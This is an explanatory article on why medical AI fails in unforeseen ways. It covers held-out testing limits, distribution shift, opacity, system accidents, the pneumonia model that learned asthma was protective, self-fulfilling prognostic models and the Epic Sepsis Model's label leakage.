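# Unforeseen failures of complex AI systems in healthcare and other safety-critical uses

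## Why some AI failures are hard to foresee

Artificial intelligence (AI) is now an ordinary part of medical care. Doctors use it to interpret scans, estimate a patient's risk of developing a condition and draft visit notes, while patients ask chatbots about their symptoms, according to *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Health Policy* (2026) by KFF, a US health policy organisation. ECRI (2026), a non-profit organisation that tests medical equipment and studies patient harm, reports that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medical devices, had authorised more than 1,600 devices containing AI by December 2026. Some AI systems, in medicine and elsewhere, have hurt people or nearly done so in ways that their makers and users did not expect, often after tests had gone well. ECRI ranked AI in diagnosis first among its patient safety concerns for 2026. Its *AI use in diagnostic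 care, rural care access* warns that diagnostic AI without strong safeguards and clinical oversight can lead to missed, delayed or wrong diagnoses.

Part of that worry is that people may trust wrong outputs, which can look authoritative. ECRI's *Navigating the AI Diagnostic Dilemma* warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement or other evidence should overrule it. Misuse of chatbots also tops ECRI's separate list of technology hazards. ECRI's *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards* describes a chatbot that wrongly told ECRI staff they could place the return electrode of an electrosurgical device over a patient's shoulder blade, which risks burns. Betsy Lehman Center's *AI chatbots top ECRI's list of health technology hazards for 2026* notes that ECRI tested only general-purpose chatbots, not those built for health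 questions. General-purpose chatbots also fall outside the device rules, and none of the 1,614 devices on the FDA's list in September 2026 used generative AI, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026).

These rankings are expert judgements. ECRI and a sister institute collect nominations, supported by the literature and event reports, and a panel weighs them (Advisory Board, *ECRI names the top 10 patient safety concerns*, 2026). Nobody has a good count of injuries from medical AI to base a ranking on, and ECRI opened its problem-reporting network to AI errors in August 2026 because such data were missing (Pennic, *ECRI Calls on Health Systems to Report Clinical AI Errors and Malfunctions*, 2026). A first place on the list is therefore decent evidence that informed people are worried, but it is a poor guide to how many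 patients have been harmed.

### What a test on past records can show

Most medical AI is trained on old records. Suppose a hospital wants early warning of patients who are about to get worse. Developers collect several years of records in which they know who got worse, set some aside, and run a training procedure on the rest. The procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model, often millions of them, until the model's output agrees as closely as possible with what happened to each patient. The developers then run the finished model on the records they set aside and count how often it is right. This held-out test guards against a model that has in effect memorised its examples and would fail on new patients.

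Such a test usually produces two figures: sensitivity, the share of people with the condition whom the model flags, and specificity, the share of people without the condition whom it doesn't flag. But a doctor looking at an alarm wants to know how likely the patient is to be ill. This is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who have the condition, and it depends heavily on how common the condition is. Suppose two hospitals use the same model, which has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. In the first, 100 of 1,000 patients are ill, and the model flags 90 ill people and 90 healthy ones, so half the alarms are right. In the second, only 10 of 1,000 patients are ill, and the model flags 9 ill people and 99 healthy ones, so one alarm in twelve is right.

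Developers often report a model's performance as a single figure, the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that the model scores a random person with the condition above a random person without it. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The AUC measures only how well the model ranks people. A hospital still has to choose the score that triggers an alarm, and if staff set it too low, even a model with a high AUC can produce too many false alarms for a ward to handle.

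A good result on held-out records, which developers set aside for testing, is evidence only about patients and records like those in the test. The held-out records come from the same pool as the training records, so any quirk of the pool is in both. If doctors at a hospital always treated one group of patients more aggressively, the model can score well by reproducing the results of that treatment, and this will count as accuracy. The test also compares the model's output with what somebody recorded, which may be a poor measure of what matters medically. And because nobody acted on the model's output when those patients were in hospital, the test provides no evidence about how nurses and doctors will respond to its alarms.

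Rare errors are also hard to foresee because tests can miss them. If a model makes no dangerous errors in 3,000 test cases, this shows with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about one in 1,000. A screening programme that uses the model on a million people could still produce up to a thousand dangerous errors.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data that developers built or tested a model on and the data it receives in use. Newsbeast's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στα νοσοκομεία*, a Greek news report on research at Sweden's Karolinska Institutet, gives the examples of a hospital buying a new scanner or changing its imaging protocol, and an intensive care unit admitting patients unlike those in the original records. Such a shift does not prove that the model has started to make mistakes, but the earlier test result is no longer reliable evidence of how well it works. Most AI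 devices do not go on learning after approval, so they do not adapt to these changes.

Regulation also has trouble with changes that occur after a device is evaluated. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time, on the assumption that it will stay largely the same. Manufacturers can now get advance approval for planned changes, which helps with updates to the model but helps less when the model stays the same and a hospital replaces its scanners.

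Checks at each hospital could catch some of this, and many hospitals run them. ASTP/ONC, the US government's health-IT office, surveyed hospitals in 2024 and found that 71% used predictive AI linked to their electronic records. Of those, 82% had evaluated at least some of their models for accuracy, and 71% had evaluated most or all of them. The hospitals reported this themselves, about half of those surveyed responded, and "evaluated" can mean anything from a careful local study to a glance at a vendor's report. Researchers who analyzed data from a year earlier concluded that more hospitals need to check models against their own patients, MedTech Dive reported.

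### Opacity

For much of current AI, inspecting the model itself does not reveal the faults that a test misses. Such models are opaque, meaning that their makers or users cannot tell why they produced a given output. Opacity has three different sources.

One source of opacity in AI systems is commercial secrecy. A vendor may know which patient data go into a risk score and how much each item counts, but decline to tell the hospital. Disclosure would fix this but do little about the second source, the size of the model. A developer with full access to a large image-reading model sees millions of numbers, and no single one of them stands for "tumour" or "shadow". Researchers can change the image and watch how the output changes, but this gives only partial evidence of why the model produced it. The third source is lack of time. Even a simple score that fits on one page is opaque in practice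 to a nurse who has a dozen patients and a new alarm every few minutes.

A rule that deals with one of these causes can leave the others in place, so it matters which is at work. Congress exempted some decision-support software from device regulation on several conditions. According to the Congressional Research Service, one is that the software lets a health professional independently review the basis for its recommendations. That condition bears on secrecy and to some extent on size, but it cannot give anyone time for the review, and software could meet it on a ward where no one ever opens the explanation.

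### Accidents in which every part works

Opacity concerns the inside of one model, but failures can also come from how the parts of a system interact. The sociologist Charles Perrow began the theory of such failures after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. *Normal Accidents* (Perrow, 1999) argues that a major accident is almost inevitable in the long run, whatever safety measures people add, when a system has both interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect each other in ways the designers did not plan. Tight coupling means that one event follows another too fast or too rigidly for anyone to step in. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they result from the system's structure, not because they are frequent. According to Psych Safety's summary, also titled *Normal Accidents*, their distinguishing feature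 is that the designers had not anticipated how the failures would interact.

On an ordinary morning in a hypothetical hospital, a doctor orders a scan for a patient with diabetes. The ordering software marks the patient as fasting, so the kitchen's software cancels breakfast. The medication schedule has no link to the kitchen, so it still lists the patient's breakfast insulin, and a nurse gives the injection on time. The patient's blood sugar drops dangerously. This is an example of interactive complexity because whoever designed the kitchen software had no reason to think about insulin. The system is also tightly coupled, since nobody can take the injection back and the staff have little time to notice the problem.

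It is debatable how far this applies to medicine. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, in its summary of Perrow's book, judged that many healthcare organisations are complex in his sense but that only hospitals are tightly coupled. Coupling also varies within a hospital. A radiologist who doubts an AI reading of a routine scan can usually look again the next day, but a surgeon steering an instrument by a screen cannot put off the decision.

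The same morning also illustrates a point that Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has made for decades: "Safety is a system property, not a component property" (*Engineering a Safer World*, quoted in Understanding Society's *System safety engineering*, 2014). No part failed that morning, since the ordering software, the kitchen, the schedule and the nurse all met their specifications.

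Leveson's standard example is the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, described in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011). As the spacecraft descended, it unfolded its landing legs, and the movement produced spurious signals. The programmers had been told that such signals meant the craft had touched down, so the software shut off the engines too early. The legs and the software both worked as specified. Reliability, the probability that a part does what its specification requires, is therefore different from safety, and making parts more reliable does not guarantee a safer system.

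This matters for the held-out test, which tests only one component. If an AI model replaced the doctor and triggered the scan whenever a risk score passed a threshold, it could be right about every patient's risk and the patient would still miss breakfast.

Perrow and Leveson disagree about what to do. Perrow thought that people should not build systems of this kind where an accident would be catastrophic, because extra safeguards add complexity and so create new ways to fail. One of his examples was the Fermi reactor in Michigan, where part of the core melted in 1966 after a piece of zirconium, installed as an extra safety feature, broke off and blocked the coolant. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues accept his examples but reject his conclusion. They argue that Perrow considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy, which means adding backups and duplicate parts. Designers can also remove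 a hazard or simplify the system, and they can limit the damage from an accident without foreseeing every cause. Ships, for example, carry lifeboats even though nobody can list every way a ship might sink. In the hospital, a warning message about fasting patients would be one more thing for busy staff to click away, whereas a single order covering both the meal and its insulin would simplify the system and make the accident much harder to cause.

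The engineers seem to have the better case here. The claim that failure is "almost inevitable" doesn't include a rate, so it is of little use to a hospital deciding whether to switch a system on. Some researchers go further than the engineers and hold that most disasters were foreseeable. But under the engineers' method, designers must work out how each part could endanger the whole system, which is probably harder when one part is an opaque model whose behaviour may change with the patients.

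Another weakness of redundancy is that it protects only against failures that happen separately. In a common-cause failure, one fault makes many copies, sites or safeguards fail together. Dulac and colleagues describe an airliner that lost oil pressure in all three engines at once because mechanics had left the sealing rings off the oil plugs on every engine.

Medical AI is vulnerable to such faults because identical software runs in many places. ASTP/ONC found that 80% of US hospitals that used predictive AI in 2024 got at least some of it from the company that supplies their electronic records. An error in a widely used model could therefore reach patients at many hospitals on the same day, and a second hospital with the same model would not provide a check on the first. The usual backup for a medical AI system is a human, but automation bias can undermine that backup too, because a doctor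 who has already seen the system's answer can no longer give a fully independent second opinion.

These failures do not require ill will. An accident here is harm that nobody intended, whether or not somebody was careless. An attack is a person's deliberate attempt, successful or not, to cause harm through or against an AI system. Leveson's *A True Sociotechnical Approach to Safety in Complex Systems* defines accidents more broadly, to include intentional losses.

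## A pneumonia model that learned asthma was protective

In the mid-1990s, researchers in Pittsburgh tried to build a computer model that would estimate each pneumonia patient's risk of dying, so that doctors could admit high-risk patients to the hospital and send the rest home with antibiotics. Pneumonia led to more than 900,000 hospital admissions in the United States in 1987. Treatment at home is far cheaper and usually more comfortable, and it may also be safer for low-risk patients.

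*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods of predicting whether a patient with pneumonia would die. It used the records of 14,199 adults admitted with pneumonia to 78 hospitals, about 11% of whom died. Each record held 46 facts from around the time of admission, such as age, blood pressure, laboratory results and whether the patient had asthma. The researchers built the models on 9,847 records and tested them on the other 4,352. Of the 30% of patients each model rated least likely to die, fewer than 1.5% died, and the models' error rates differed by at most one percentage point.

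One of the eight was a neural network, which passes the facts through layers of simple calculations with adjustable weights, about 600 in this case. The researchers noted that it was hard to see what a trained network had learned by inspecting it. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) recall in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that neural networks were the most accurate models in the project. On one dataset the network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard method that multiplies each fact by a single weight and adds up the results.

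The gap between the network's 0.863 and logistic regression's 0.77 overstates the network's advantage. Both scores come from *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), which used a second, smaller dataset of 2,287 patients to predict any "dire outcome", meaning death, a severe complication or certain emergencies that led to intensive care. Logistic regression had scored about 0.83 with fewer training records and dropped to 0.77 with the full set, possibly because of how the researchers chose its variables. A set of 35 plain if-then rules scored 0.851, not significantly worse than the network. On the larger dataset, the network beat logistic regression by only about 0.02. So when the researchers later had to choose between accuracy and a model they could read, they had less accuracy to lose than the gap on the smaller dataset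 suggests.

### The asthma rule

The if-then rules came from a program that searches patient records for combinations of findings associated with survival or death. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) gives two ordinary examples: a patient under 23 with a blood oxygen reading above 47.5 is at low risk, and a patient with a systolic blood pressure below 60 is at high risk. The doctors on the project wanted no more than about 1% of "low risk" patients to die, so the researchers made the program treat a missed death as many times worse than a needless admission. With a ratio of 30 to 1, it labelled 1,521 of the 4,352 test patients as low risk, 15 of whom died.

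On one of the pneumonia datasets, the program also produced a rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. The rule is medically absurd, since asthma already makes breathing harder, but it reflected a real pattern in the data. According to Caruana and colleagues, hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with a history of asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than other pneumonia patients.

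Some invented numbers show how this misleads a model. Suppose 1,000 people with asthma catch pneumonia, and 200 would die if doctors sent them home. The doctors know the danger and put them all in intensive care, so only 50 die. Among 1,000 patients without asthma, who get ordinary care, 110 die. The training data contains only the 46 facts about each patient, none of which is the treatment, and whether the patient lived. The model therefore gives people with asthma a 5% risk of death and everyone else an 11% risk.

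The mistaken prediction also scores well on the held-out test, because the patients with asthma in those records got the same intensive care and about 5% of them died too. A model that gave the useful answer, a 20% risk for a patient with asthma whom doctors send home, would overestimate the recorded death rate fourfold and score worse. More records would only make the 5% estimate more precise. A test at another hospital would not reveal the mistake either, if doctors there also gave these patients intensive care. The model would make the same error for patients with asthma at every hospital that used it.

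The researchers knew of the general weakness. Their larger dataset contained only hospital patients, and Ambrosino and colleagues pointed out that a model built on it predicts the risk of dying in hospital. The researchers were using survival in hospital as a proxy for safety at home. Cooper and colleagues stated in their 1997 study that this required assuming that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. Randomly assigning patients to home or hospital could test this assumption, but the researchers considered it unethical because some severely ill people would be sent home. They had no way to tell which patients would break the assumption.

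The project's later estimate of the benefits depends on the same assumption. In Cooper and colleagues' 2005 study, the network would have sent home 394 of 686 test patients, of whom 5 (1.3%) had a dire outcome. Doctors had sent home 280, of whom 5 (1.8%) did. The researchers calculated that admitting fewer patients could save about $1.5 billion a year across US emergency departments. But 132 of the network's 394 had been in hospital, and the calculation assumes that they would have done equally well at home. The researchers acknowledged this and called the analysis preliminary. The assumption is probably right for most people at such low risk, but it is wrong for anyone who did well because of hospital care, and there is no way to tell from the 1.3% figure how many of the 132 did.

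Nobody used the network on patients. Caruana and colleagues reason that if the rule program had found the asthma pattern, the network had certainly found it too. This inference is fairly safe, since the network fit the outcomes at least as well. The researchers could have repaired this fault, for example by removing asthma from the inputs or retraining the network without asthma patients. They rejected the network because they had no way of knowing what else was wrong with it. If pregnant women with pneumonia also got unusually aggressive care, the network might recommend sending them home as well. The researchers went ahead only with models that people could read, such as logistic regression. That model contained the asthma pattern too, but as a single negative weight that anyone could change to zero or to a positive number.

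### A model that doctors can read and edit

Logistic regression is easy to read partly because it is crude. With one weight for age, each extra year has to add the same amount to the score, whether the patient is 30 or 80. A generalised additive model (GAM) replaces each weight with a curve:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

Here y is 1 if the patient dies and 0 if not, so E[y] is the predicted probability of death. The x's are the p facts about the patient, and each f is a curve that training fits to one fact. The starting value β₀ represents the average risk. The function g turns the probability into log odds, ln(E[y]/(1 − E[y])), because log odds can be added up without producing a risk below 0% or above 100%.

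The pneumonia model that Caruana and colleagues built from the 14,199 records starts at about −2.2, which corresponds to a risk of 10%. Being under 50 subtracts 0.27, which lowers the risk to about 8% if no other factor changes the score. Being 86 adds 0.35 and raises the risk to about 14%. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least 1, for a risk of at least 23%.

The researchers also added terms of the form fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ), which let the model consider some pairs of facts together. For instance, cancer adds the most risk in the youngest patients, which neither the age curve nor the cancer curve could show alone. A heat map can display each pair. The final model used 10 of 1,035 possible pairs and had 56 terms in all. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, a method that combines many decision trees and is much harder to read. The 1990s network had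 a similar AUC, so on this problem making the model readable reduced its performance little or not at all.

A doctor can view the model as a list of graphs, each showing how one fact about the patient raises or lowers the predicted risk. The asthma graph shows a lower value for "yes" than for "no". The doctor can delete that graph or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. The other graphs stay the same because the model adds their values together.

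Choosing the right value is harder. Deleting the graph means assuming that asthma makes no difference, which is still wrong for a patient whom doctors might send home. A better value has to come from medical knowledge, because the dataset includes no patients treated at home. Retraining the model without asthma could also bring back part of the error, since wheezing and chronic lung disease often occur with asthma and their graphs could then reflect some of its apparent protective effect.

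The graphs also showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to protect patients. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive treatment. Researchers on the 1990s project had not noticed either pattern. The odd shape of the heart rate graph led Caruana's team to discover that the dataset contained no heart rates between 40 and 120. Whoever compiled it had entered both normal and missing readings as zero.

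### Predictions that help to make themselves true

If doctors had followed the asthma rule, they would have sent people with asthma home, and more of these patients would have died than the model predicted. The model's accuracy would have dropped, and someone monitoring it might have noticed, but only after the deaths. Some models do harm without this warning. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) examine models whose AUC stays the same or improves while their use makes a group of patients worse off.

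Suppose that a hospital has always given everyone with a certain disease the same treatment. In group A 60% of patients survive, and in group B 80% do. The hospital then introduces a model that correctly predicts worse survival in group A. Treatment is scarce, so doctors reserve it for the patients with the better outlook. Without treatment, survival in group A falls to 30%. With 100 patients in each group, the results are:

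| | Before the model | After the model |
|---|---|---|
| Survival in group A | 60% | 30% |
| Survival in group B | 80% | 80% |
| Gap between the groups | 20 points | 50 points |
| Deaths among 200 patients | 60 | 90 |
| AUC | 0.62 | 0.75 |

The AUC, counting ties as half, rises because more of the deaths are now in the group the model ranked lower. Thirty more people have died, but a hospital that monitors only the AUC would conclude that the model is working better.

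Van Amsterdam and colleagues give a hypothetical example from cancer care. A hospital wants to spare patients near the end of life the side effects of radiotherapy, so it reserves the treatment for those likely to live longest. A model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner, so they don't receive it. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the hospital is now treating the people who benefit least. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) describes a similar risk with ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. If doctors never offer it to patients with a predicted survival below 10%, such as some stem-cell transplant recipients, these patients' survival may get worse, and nobody would find out whether improved machines could now save them.

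A model's AUC can fall because doctors are using the model to prevent harm. Suppose that, without a preventive drug, 30 of 100 high-risk people and 10 of 100 low-risk people have heart attacks. Doctors then use the model to identify the high-risk group and give them the drug, and that group's heart attacks fall to 15. The total drops from 40 to 25, but the AUC also falls, from about 0.66 to 0.56, because the two groups' risks are now closer. If the hospital withdrew the model for poor performance, heart attacks would rise again.

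Another common check is calibration, which compares predicted probabilities with what happens. The model in the example with groups A and B would fail this check, because it predicts 60% survival in group A and only 30% survive. But the heart attack model would fail it too. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, then either it changed no one's treatment or the changes did not affect outcomes. A useful model therefore has to lose some calibration. The direction of the error is a clue to whether patients did better or worse, but sicker patients or a new drug could produce the same error.

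These proofs cover a deliberately simple case in which the model uses a single yes-or-no fact, doctors previously treated everyone or no one, and the mix of patients stays the same. In that case, if a treatment helps both groups and doctors withhold it from the group with the worse predicted outcome, the AUC cannot fall, however good or bad the model was to begin with. Numerical experiments on simulated patients show that the problem can arise with ordinary treatment effects, sometimes with a rise in AUC of more than 0.1, but they don't measure how often it happens in hospitals.

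A prediction can also do harm without changing the patient's outcome. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (2024) discusses predictions that change only how an outcome comes about. If a patient would have died anyway, but dies after doctors stop treatment because of a prediction, the death seems to confirm the prediction and nobody learns whether it was right. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) warns that an AI system could make this worse by learning from the results of its own decisions, and suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. This seems sensible, but a hospital would have to record when a prediction had affected treatment, and doctors may not always know whether it had.

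The more direct remedy is to measure what happens to patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend trials that randomly give some doctors access to the model and compare their patients with those of other doctors. The pneumonia researchers proposed much the same in 1997. This design avoids their ethical problem because a doctor still makes the final decision for every patient. Cooper and colleagues' 2005 study cites a similar trial with 1,743 pneumonia patients, in which giving doctors a model's mortality predictions reduced the use of hospital resources without harming patients. Yet according to van Amsterdam and colleagues, US and European regulators' guidance on monitoring AI after approval still concentrates on predictive performance.

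### Is a readable model a safer one?

Caruana (2017) concluded from the pneumonia project that a human expert must be able to understand and edit a model before anyone uses it on patients. In a talk, he said that without this, even a hypothetical model built on the records of a million patients, with thousands of good clinical facts and an AUC of 0.95 on test data, would not be safe to use. The asthma rule is good evidence for his view, because no test on held-out records could have exposed it, but a person who read it saw at once that something was wrong.

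One alternative is to keep the opaque model and explain its outputs afterwards, either by varying its inputs or by fitting a simple model that imitates it for patients similar to the one in question. Such an explanation is an approximation, and it can be wrong about the unusual patients who matter most. Even an accurate explanation can give false reassurance. For a 75-year-old with asthma and a high fever, it might list age and fever as the main reasons for the predicted risk and leave out asthma because its contribution is smaller. The doctor would see nothing wrong with the explanation, even though the predicted risk was too low.

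Still, a researcher who thought to check could easily have found the asthma fault in the network by switching asthma from "no" to "yes" for a few hundred patients and watching the predicted risk fall. A readable model's graphs show the pattern even to people who had no reason to suspect it. This works for data such as age and blood pressure, where each input means something to a doctor. It is much less useful for a scan made up of millions of pixels, where an imperfect explanation may be the best anyone can get.

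Errors can go unnoticed even in readable models. The pneumonia project chose models that people could read, yet the researchers did not notice that chronic lung disease and chest pain also seemed to protect patients. Both patterns were discovered about twenty years later. People probably caught the asthma rule because it was absurd, and a false pattern that agreed with what doctors already believed would have attracted less attention. Experts who edit a model may also "correct" a pattern that is surprising but true. In the 2015 model, the risk of death jumps at ages 67 and 86, and Caruana and colleagues could not tell whether the jumps were due to chance or to real changes, such as retirement or different treatment of the very old.

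Large models are also harder to check. The same researchers built a second model, with more than 4,000 terms, to predict whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. They call it surprisingly intelligible, and demonstrate this by showing the six most important terms for each of three patients. This may well help a doctor understand a single prediction, but it is a poor way to find another rule like the asthma one, because a dangerous term could rank low for almost every patient and hardly anybody will check 4,000 graphs.

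The 2025 work on self-fulfilling predictions raises a more basic objection. The models in its proofs use a single yes-or-no fact, so they are about as easy to understand as a model can be. A cancer doctor could read "patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner", agree, and still harm patients by acting on it. Reading the model cannot reveal the mistake, because the model is correct. The mistake is using a prediction of who will die to decide who will benefit from treatment, and correcting it requires information about the treatment's effects.

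Caruana's rule is therefore too weak to guarantee safety, and a trial of the model in use is better evidence. But a trial can miss harm to a small group. If one in twenty of the 1,743 patients in the pneumonia trial had asthma, that would be about 87 people, split between doctors who used the model and doctors who didn't. A few extra deaths among them could easily go unnoticed in the overall average, whereas anyone who looked at the asthma graph would have known to check that group.

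## Sepsis alerts and care scores that predicted the wrong thing

The Epic Sepsis Model was running in hundreds of US hospitals before outside researchers had properly tested it, whereas the pneumonia network never reached patients. In sepsis, a severe reaction to an infection causes organs to start failing. About one in three patients who die in a US hospital has it, according to *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an article from the University of Michigan's health policy institute. Early antibiotics and fluids save lives, but the early signs, such as fever and a fast pulse, have many other causes. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, told the institute that doctors often cannot tell that sepsis is developing, though they can be certain afterwards.

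Epic Systems sells electronic health records software, which 56% of US hospitals and health systems were using in 2021. It released the sepsis model in 2018. The model is a form of logistic regression, the method that the pneumonia researchers considered readable, but Epic kept the details proprietary. About every 15 minutes, the model uses data from a patient's record to calculate a score from 0 to 100, and staff get an alert if the score reaches a threshold set by the hospital. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic built and tested the model on 405,000 patient encounters. Epic told hospitals that the model's AUC was between 0.76 and 0.83.

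### The Michigan test

In 2021 Singh and his colleagues published a test of the model on their own hospital's patients. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 27,697 patients who had 38,455 hospitalisations between December 2018 and October 2019, 2,552 of them with sepsis. The model's AUC was only 0.63. At a threshold of 6, within the range Epic recommends, it flagged 6,971 hospitalisations but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis.

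For every 1,000 hospitalisations, that works out roughly as follows:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 22 | 44 | 66 |
| No sepsis | 159 | 775 | 934 |
| Total | 181 | 819 | 1,000 |

The sensitivity is 22 out of 66, or 33%. The specificity is 775 out of 934, or 83%, which leaves 159 false alarms. The positive predictive value is 22 out of 181, or 12%, so staff have to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

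The table also shows how little a doctor learns from the model. Before the doctor looks at the score, a patient's chance of sepsis is 6.6%. An alert raises it to 12%, while the absence of an alert lowers it only to 5.4%, which is too small a drop to be reassuring.

A ward that admits 20 patients a week would take about a year to reach 1,000 hospitalisations. The alert would flag three or four patients a week, but only about one flagged patient every two weeks would have sepsis. People who keep checking alarms and finding nothing tend to check more slowly or stop checking. This is called alert fatigue, and it can delay or prevent the response to correct alerts too. Many trainee doctors already consider sepsis alerts disruptive and unhelpful, according to *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees*. Twice as many patients on this ward would have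 sepsis without an alert as with one, and anyone who took the lack of an alert as reassurance would be slower to notice them.

Epic disputed the study, telling Jercich that the Michigan team had picked a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to flag many possible cases, and that a higher one would give ward doctors and nurses fewer false alarms. That is true, but raising the threshold can only increase the number of missed cases, and the model was already missing two-thirds of them. Changing the threshold also doesn't change the AUC.

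Epic's better argument was that the model was meant to find patients who are hard to recognise, and that in Michigan it would probably have identified 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed. These patients had sepsis and did not get antibiotics in time. The researchers reported the same 183 as evidence of how little the model added, since they made up only 7% of the sepsis cases. The model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations, which is about 38 checks for each of the 183 patients. If a check took a nurse five minutes, it would take about three hours of work to give one person with sepsis a chance of earlier treatment. Many hospitals would think this worthwhile, assuming that the nurse does the 38th check as carefully as the first and that the hospital has no better use for the three hours.

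### Predicting what doctors already suspected

The gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's comes largely from what each side counted as sepsis, and when. A developer must label every past patient with the answer the model should learn to predict. Records don't reliably show whether or when a patient had sepsis, so developers use a proxy label, a recorded quantity that stands in for what matters. According to Singh, Epic used billing codes and set the start of sepsis at the moment a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Hospitals and departments bill differently, so the codes are an unreliable guide to who had sepsis. The timing is a more serious problem. Singh told IHPI that Epic had in effect built a model to predict sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it.

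The model's inputs made this worse because they included antibiotic orders. Imagine two patients who develop sepsis on the same afternoon. A doctor is worried about the first and orders antibiotics, and the score rises fifteen minutes later. The hospital later bills for sepsis, and the prediction counts as a success, though it gave the doctor no new information. Nobody is worried about the second patient, so the record contains no antibiotics and the score stays low. If this patient dies without a sepsis diagnosis, there may be no billing code for sepsis either, and the low score will count as correct in the developer's data.

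Researchers call this label leakage: information about the answer gets into the inputs. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much of the Epic model's performance came from predictions it made too late. They used 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan between 2018 and 2020, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. For each one they found the first sign in the record that doctors suspected sepsis, which could be an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test that can show that tissues are short of oxygen). In 85% of the sepsis cases, this came before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. They then scored the same model three times, each time leaving out more of the late predictions:

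| Predictions counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before doctors first acted | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model looks excellent when predictions from the whole stay are counted, and a hospital could accurately report an AUC of 0.87. But the whole stay includes the time after doctors have started treatment, when they no longer need an alert. Before treatment, when an alert could help, the model ranked patients no better than chance.

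Some of this drop would have happened to any model, because fewer test results are available early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues tried to allow for this by building a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, age and similar data, but none of the doctors' orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. That is a drop of 0.09, compared with 0.15 for the Epic model, so as a crude estimate, more than half of the Epic model's loss reflects the difficulty of early prediction and the rest reflects its dependence on what doctors were doing. The method may also have slightly underestimated the Epic model's performance, because it used each patient's highest score, and patients treated within an hour of arrival had very few scores to choose from.

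The study is also not independent confirmation of the 2021 result, since it used the same hospital and some of the same patients. But Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues tested the model elsewhere, in two county emergency departments, and found much the same problem with timing in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (2024). The model caught 14.7% of sepsis cases. Half of its alerts came after sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

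An Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had studied the same model in real clinical settings, with different workflows, and had published on its positive impact on patients. That could be true despite the findings above. An alert that adds nothing to what one doctor already suspects might still prompt a colleague to act faster, or remind a busy team to complete care it had started. But that benefit would come from the reminder, and a hospital could get it from a much simpler tool. Kamran and colleagues also cite a study in which patients with sepsis did not get antibiotics any sooner when hospitals used the model.

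### Variation between hospitals, and a revised model

The model's accuracy also varied by hospital. IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals between January 2020 and June 2022. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses at once. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from a very sick patient's other problems, and that such models may be most useful at hospitals whose patients are less ill. This is a problem for hospitals buying the model, because those with the most sepsis have the most to gain from a good alert.

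Epic released a revised version in 2022 that addressed several of the criticisms. It combines many small decision trees in place of one weighted sum, and each hospital can tune it on its own past patients. It also replaces the billing-code label with Sepsis-3, a clinical definition that requires signs of organ failure close in time to a suspected infection.

The new version is clearly better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covers 227,091 encounters at four US health systems after each had switched to the new model, while the old one kept running silently. The new model's AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, depending on the site, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86 in its own tests, so this time the results were consistent with the developer's figures. When only predictions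 made before doctors acted were counted, the AUC fell by just 0.01 to 0.03, and at Michigan it was 0.80. Among the cases the model caught, the typical warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before doctors acted.

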